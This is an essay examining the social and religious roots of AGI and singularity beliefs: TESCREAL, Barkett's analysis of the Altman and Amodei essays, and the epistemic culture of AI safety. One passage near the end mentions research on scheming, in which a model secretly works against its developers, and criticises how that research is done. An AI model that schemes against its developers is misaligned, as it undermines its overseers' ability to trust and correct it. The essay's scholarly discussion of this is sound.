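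A resemblance between a religion and a technology also doesn't show that one shaped the other. Both may promise an escape from death because most people fear it. Geraci has since made the stronger claim that the technological promise descends from the religious one. ThePrint's *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an extract from one of his later books, traces science's promise of salvation to Christian theology and its vision of cosmic transformation.

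Christianity predates the idea of a singularity, and it reached nearly everyone who grew up in Europe or America, including the sceptics. An influence that most Western computer scientists share can't explain why a few of them expected a singularity while the rest thought the idea absurd. A defender of Geraci could answer that Christianity's influence explains why the story feels familiar to so many audiences, and that differences between individuals have other causes.

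Comparing countries would test that answer, and Geraci's later book compares India with the United States. China is another useful case, because the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba adopted AGI or superintelligence as a goal in a country that Christianity never dominated. But they may have taken the goal from Californians, in which case they could have absorbed the theology without noticing.

The anthropologist Abou Farman proposed a different origin in *On Not Dying* (2020), after fieldwork among people who hope to extend their lives indefinitely through technology. He traced their hopes to tensions inside secular thought, which offers no soul or afterlife and leaves people with a short life in a purposeless universe. In Farman's account, technological immortality appeals to people because they lack a religion, whereas Geraci thinks they have inherited part of one. Both scholars describe much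 the same hopes, so we can't tell from the hopes alone which of them is right.

### Seven ideologies and a family tree

Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent about ten years in the movements they discuss, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, argued in the journal *First Monday* in 2024 that an ideology drives the pursuit of AGI. In a public conversation published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they explain that their draft had become unmanageable because each time they mentioned Bostrom, for example, they had to add that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the extropian movement, had helped to found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with effective altruists. They invented the acronym TESCREAL to save space.

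| Letters | Movement | Central belief |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance human bodies and minds radically |
| E | Extropianism | Humans should overcome their limits, settle space and become new kinds of being; the first organised form of transhumanism |
| S | Singularitarianism | Superhuman machine intelligence is coming and will transform everything |
| C | Cosmism | Humans or their successors should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
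| R | Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide much better; the community that Yudkowsky founded |
| EA | Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good they can |
| L | Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

Torres and Gebru connect these movements to eugenics by a genealogy:

1. Early twentieth-century eugenicists tried to change a population's traits by influencing who had children.
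2. Some of them wanted humanity to transcend itself as well as improve. The biologist Julian Huxley promoted the word "transhumanism", which Globaia, in a digest of the paper, dates to 1957. Huxley became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.
3. From the 1970s, genetic engineering offered a way to change individuals directly, without waiting generations for selective breeding. Modern transhumanism took up this second kind of eugenics in the late 1980s and early 1990s.
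4. The other movements grew out of transhumanism or shared members, conferences and donors with it.
5. People from these movements founded and funded the laboratories that set out to build AGI.
6. The racism, ableism and other prejudices of the old eugenicists therefore remain widespread in the AGI movement. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from the institute that Gebru founded, the results are systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability.

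The evidence linking these circles to the AI laboratories is fairly sound. Legg, Thiel and Tallinn all moved between the two. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), Torres said that Altman has openly credited Yudkowsky with getting him and many others interested in AGI.

The final step doesn't follow from the others, because a movement can abandon its ancestors' views. Torres collected present-day statements that they considered shocking, including approving citations by leading longtermists of Charles Murray, whom Torres calls a racist. But a collection of examples can't show that such views are more common among AI safety researchers than among, for example, economists. Gebru's remark that eugenicists also wanted to do the most good possible is even weaker evidence, since she also said that everybody describes themselves that way. A company with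 purely commercial motives could also sell a face-recognition system that gets innocent people arrested, so the harm is poor evidence of the ideology.

Torres told Hendrix that profit is enough to explain what an oil company does, but explains at most half of why DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic exist. Torres also said that without these ideologies people "almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now". That last claim goes too far, since Turing and the Dartmouth group wanted human-level machines before any of the later movements existed. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* gives a more commercial history, in which companies such as OpenAI revived the term AGI in the 2010s and later made it "central to their marketing efforts". Torres better explains why the founders began, while the institute better explains why the term spread to companies like Meta. Torres also accepts that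 many employees of these laboratories reject the ideology or have never heard of it.

The writer Brennan objects in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label groups together people who disagree about almost everything. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays AI is responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. An effective altruist may fear advanced AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Gebru herself conceded to Truthdig that rationalists and effective altruists need not be transhumanists.

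Brennan does find the concept useful for identifying premises that opponents share but seldom mention. A medieval peasant who heard American politicians arguing would notice that both parties believe in elections and free speech. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both believe that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to decide it. But Brennan thinks Torres is wrong to treat everyone who joins the conversation as a believer in the whole bundle.

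Torres and Gebru could reply that they are describing a network, whose members need not agree. Bankman-Fried's money went to Anthropic whether or not its staff shared his opinions. Brennan's criticism refutes the TESCREAL argument as a theory of what these people believe, but not as a history of who met and funded whom.

Torres and Brennan also disagree about whether longtermism is dangerous. Torres cites an estimate that 10<sup>58</sup> people could live in the future. On that estimate, a project that cut the risk of extinction by one part in 10<sup>40</sup> would save 10<sup>18</sup> people on average, and anyone who took this calculation seriously could justify almost any harm to people alive today. Brennan answers that longtermists regard such arguments as paradoxes to solve and don't act on them, and that they worry about AI because they think catastrophe is fairly likely and fairly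 near.

Counting future people matters to the argument only when the probability of catastrophe is small. If AI has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, the expected loss is 800 million lives, which is alarming without counting future people. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is eight lives, and AI could be the world's most urgent problem only if future people are counted. Tallinn's "double digits" and the 5% median in the survey of AI researchers are both high enough to justify alarm out of ordinary concern for people now alive.

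Brennan is mostly right that the real dispute is about facts, but one part of it is about values. Torres points out that some longtermists define "humanity" to include whatever beings descend from us, so our species could vanish without "human extinction" having occurred. People who agreed on every forecast could still disagree about whether that would be a tragedy.

### Two essays and four moves

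The TESCREAL argument concerns what founders believed before they started their companies. Barkett studied how company heads use the idea. He compared two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000). Altman writes like a prophet and Amodei like a cautious scientist, but Barkett found the same four rhetorical moves in both essays.

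In *self-exemption*, a writer rejects the role of prophet but makes prophecies anyway. Amodei says he has avoided writing about AI's benefits because it can sound like propaganda, and that he dislikes AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts that AI could end most cancer, double the human lifespan and secure the lasting triumph of liberal democracy, which he calls "eternal 1991".

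*Teleological naturalisation* makes a set of decisions look like the natural course of history. Altman's essay moves from the Stone Age to the Agricultural Age, the Industrial Age and now the Intelligence Age, as if AI were simply the next stage. He reduces decades of rival methods and expensive bets to three words, "deep learning worked".

In *qualified acknowledgment*, the writer admits a risk but doesn't change the argument. Altman grants that AI will change jobs, but he isn't worried that people will run out of things to do. He writes that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter, and that a lamplighter who saw the modern world would find its prosperity unimaginable. The comparison makes a reader who worries about losing a job seem short-sighted.

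*Implicit indispensability* means presenting the company as necessary without advertising it. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors, and Amodei names Anthropic only twice. The word "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the firm. If only very powerful AI can cure these diseases, the few companies able to build it have little need to promote themselves.

Barkett thinks public relations doesn't fully explain the likeness. Because the two rivals had different views of risk, they had good reason to sound different, so he argues that the shared structure must come partly from their position. A private firm that wants authority over everyone's future without being elected has to present that future as both certain and beneficial. He concedes that imitation and market pressure may also have contributed.

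His examples don't all support him. The sentence he cites as Altman's self-exemption only admits that AI brings serious risks, which is qualified acknowledgment, so he has found self-exemption only in Amodei. He also holds that Amodei's concessions leave the predictions untouched. But after listing five limits on what intelligence can do, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data, Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. That is a huge claim, but still much smaller than an intelligence explosion that remakes the world in weeks.

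Altman's history is a further problem for the idea that people call AI inevitable because of the positions they hold. He had already called AI all but unstoppable in his private email to Musk, before OpenAI existed, and Vinge had done so with no company to promote. Running a laboratory may give people a reason to repeat the claim, but some of them already believed it.

Two texts also can't show how readers responded to them. Barkett acknowledges this and describes the essays as attempts to establish a vision, which may or may not have succeeded. The lamplighter passage might have left a reader more worried. Researchers could give people the essays with and without each move, as psychologists have done with articles about AI, then ask whether they think governments could still choose a different course. They could also compare essays by the heads of biotechnology or energy companies. If those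 contain the same four moves, Barkett's finding would describe how executives write about the future in general, not just how they write about AI.

Some evidence comes from outside the industry. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four present AI as inevitable and massively disruptive, and support this by invoking a grand national past and the threat of foreign competition. Each government then presents its own leadership as the way to a good outcome. The strategies tell almost the same story, although the futures they describe differ a great deal, in line with each country's politics and economy.

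Elected governments use such language too, which supports Barkett's view that it suits institutions seeking authority but weakens his claim that OpenAI and Anthropic are in a special position. Governments can also do more than these companies to make the prediction come true. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that a state's heavy spending on its imagined future helps to lock that future in. However, they studied strategies from before ChatGPT, and a government can consider AI inevitable without expecting machines to redesign themselves.

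Somebody will surely build more AI, but people still decide how fast, for what purposes and under whose rules. In Hendrix's interview, Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue in which Torres and Gebru's paper appeared, answered a version of the objection that AI may really be hard to stop and that calling it inevitable would then be accurate. She pointed out that companies decide every day not to build things because they wouldn't be profitable, and that governments license cars and drivers.

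### How a field trains its newcomers

Besides speeches and essays that reach the public, a research field needs people who will spend their careers on the idea. In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, noticed that a small, tight-knit community worried about superintelligence was about to receive a lot of Bankman-Fried's money. She asked her co-authors why their study would matter if the community dissolved within a year. Bankman-Fried's fortune collapsed, but the community kept growing.

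In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) call the AI safety community an *epistemic community*, a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined its online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Their introduction follows an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and finds forums about how to do the most good. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company, spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums, and eventually notices that politicians have begun to use the community's ideas.

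The route into AI safety work depends on donor money. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. The same small circle of donors pays for much of the training. Applications to one programme, MATS, which pairs beginners with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to enter as Harvard. Jacob Metcalf, Burrell's co-editor, told Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships that place people in the US Congress.

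Not everyone who takes the money shares the ideas. Bankman-Fried's fund paid some universities to release computer science professors from teaching for a term, and according to Ahmed, some of the professors thought of it as an ordinary grant. She also found posts in which members advised one another to play down a project's links to effective altruism. Scientists normally have to disclose research funding from the tobacco industry, and Ahmed thinks a similar rule would help outsiders see when many of the people promoting an idea have the same funder.

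Members of a community that recruits this way will tend to agree with each other whether or not they are right. Suppose 1,000 students hear the argument that AI may cause a catastrophe, and it convinces 100 of them. All 100 join the field, along with nine of the other 900, who simply like the work. More than 90% of people in the field then accept the argument, but their agreement is little evidence for it, because most of the students it failed to convince never joined. For that reason, the survey of people who publish at AI conferences is better evidence of expert opinion than a poll of safety researchers would be.

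Selection happens in every science, though, and people who doubt evolution seldom become evolutionary biologists. The safety researchers also had little choice about building their own institutions, because waiting for universities to accept their work would have meant having no field. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that for years most academics considered the work "very fringe". Another academic compared the usual reaction to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

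Members of the community also sometimes disagree with each other. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts and found more opposition to the standard views than expected, and that the field was split on many important questions. Some of the sharpest criticism has come from insiders. For example, Karnofsky criticized Yudkowsky's institute, and METR criticized Anthropic's risk reports.

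Critics of the field's insularity reply that such disputes take place among people who already share the main premises. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. To join the Alignment Forum, where much of the research first appears, a person has to win the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough.

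The drawback is clearest in research on *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against its developers. A group of researchers quoted by *Transformer* compared this research with the ape-language projects of fifty years ago, whose scientists were so eager to find language that they saw it in ordinary gestures. The group noted that most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected powerful AI soon. They wanted stricter experiments because they thought scheming might be real.

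### Perhaps the believers read the evidence well

A simpler explanation is that some people judged the evidence correctly. They expected general systems to overtake people at difficult intellectual work within decades, when most experts thought the idea foolish, and in mathematics and programming this has largely happened.

The origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. If a man runs out of a theatre because he dreamed that it would burn down, his dream isn't evidence for or against a fire, and the audience should look for smoke. Similarly, learning that someone took up AI after reading Kurzweil is a reason to stop treating that person's confidence as evidence and to judge the likelihood of a singularity from the other evidence. It is not a reason to think a singularity less likely than that other evidence suggests.

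Critics sometimes mix explanations of why people believe in the singularity with arguments about whether they are right. Grba describes the singularity as a vehicle for "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality", which is a claim about the people who believe in it. He also argues that intelligence is a biological phenomenon that computers may be unable to reproduce. Only the second point could show that the believers are mistaken, and developments over the last two years have weakened it.

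A belief's origin matters when it shows that people would have held the belief whatever the facts were. The record of failed predictions is more useful than the belief's ancestry because it shows how reliable the forecasters have been. That record is evidence against confident dates for a singularity, and somewhat weaker evidence against the idea that machines will eventually bring one about.

Sociologists have to explain scepticism in the same way. David Bloor, a sociologist, proposed in the 1970s that they should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. An academic who dismissed AGI in 2010 was also following colleagues, protecting a reputation and reading what the profession read. If having social causes discredited a belief, it would discredit that academic's scepticism too.

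Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both changed their minds in 2023 and began to take superintelligence seriously. Torres remembers long conversations, years before ChatGPT, about how to persuade them and how hard it was. Gebru, who knew Bengio, attributes his change to conversations with the physicist Max Tegmark and likens it to a religious conversion. But earlier efforts at persuasion had failed for years, so the more likely reason is that the models were much better by 2023, although publicity and money had grown as well.

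The evidence supports some parts of the narrative much better than others. A machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis is good evidence that machines can do original intellectual work, and some evidence that they will soon do most AI research. It provides hardly any evidence that people will live forever, that liberal democracy will win permanently or that minds should spread through the galaxy. Social explanations are most useful for beliefs that went beyond the evidence, such as these last three, or the confidence of people who already expected superintelligence in 2000, when computers could barely recognise a cat.

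### Who should choose the goals

Even a perfect forecaster would have no special right to decide what AI researchers should work on. An engineer may correctly predict that a dam will hold, but someone else has to decide whether to flood the valley, because that depends on how much the land matters to the people who live there. Barkett similarly argues that Altman's and Amodei's visions are no substitute for a wider discussion of which future to pursue, though he doesn't argue that they are wrong about the future.

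Accuracy is an especially poor qualification when forecasters are also building what they predict. OpenAI showed that it can carry out a plan when it announced its research intern on schedule, but not that an automated researcher was a better use of the computers than the mathematics research it gave lower priority.

The people with the most at stake often have very little say in AI's goals. Amodei suggests that AI could bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person within a decade. If he is right, hundreds of millions of people would gain enormously, but Barkett points out that they appear in his essay only as beneficiaries. They might have wanted the same gains sooner, or preferred to start with cheaper, more modest systems. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Torres and Gebru's own preference as a call for well-scoped systems with a definite purpose, but this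 is also a choice about goals, and Africans would be entitled to reject it.

The laboratories' understanding of the technology is the best argument for leaving the choice to them, and it gives them a strong claim to be heard. Their claim to decide is weaker because they also stand to make a great deal of money. Barkett proposes public forums where companies would have to appear as commercial parties with their own interests, and where someone would point out where development could still take a different course.

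He admits that such forums would be hard to run. When a community discusses where to store nuclear waste, experts can tell it roughly what the dangers are, but AI developers often can't say what their next system will be able to do. Metcalf adds that the methods social scientists use to learn what people want work well in a neighbourhood or a clinic, but that nobody knows how to use them for a product meant for everyone on Earth.

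Some of the relevant facts require no prediction. For example, a company knows how much of its computing power goes to making models more capable and how much to making them safe. Citizens could judge that split without understanding neural networks, but they would need the figures, and Anthropic dropped the planned check of those figures from METR's assessment.
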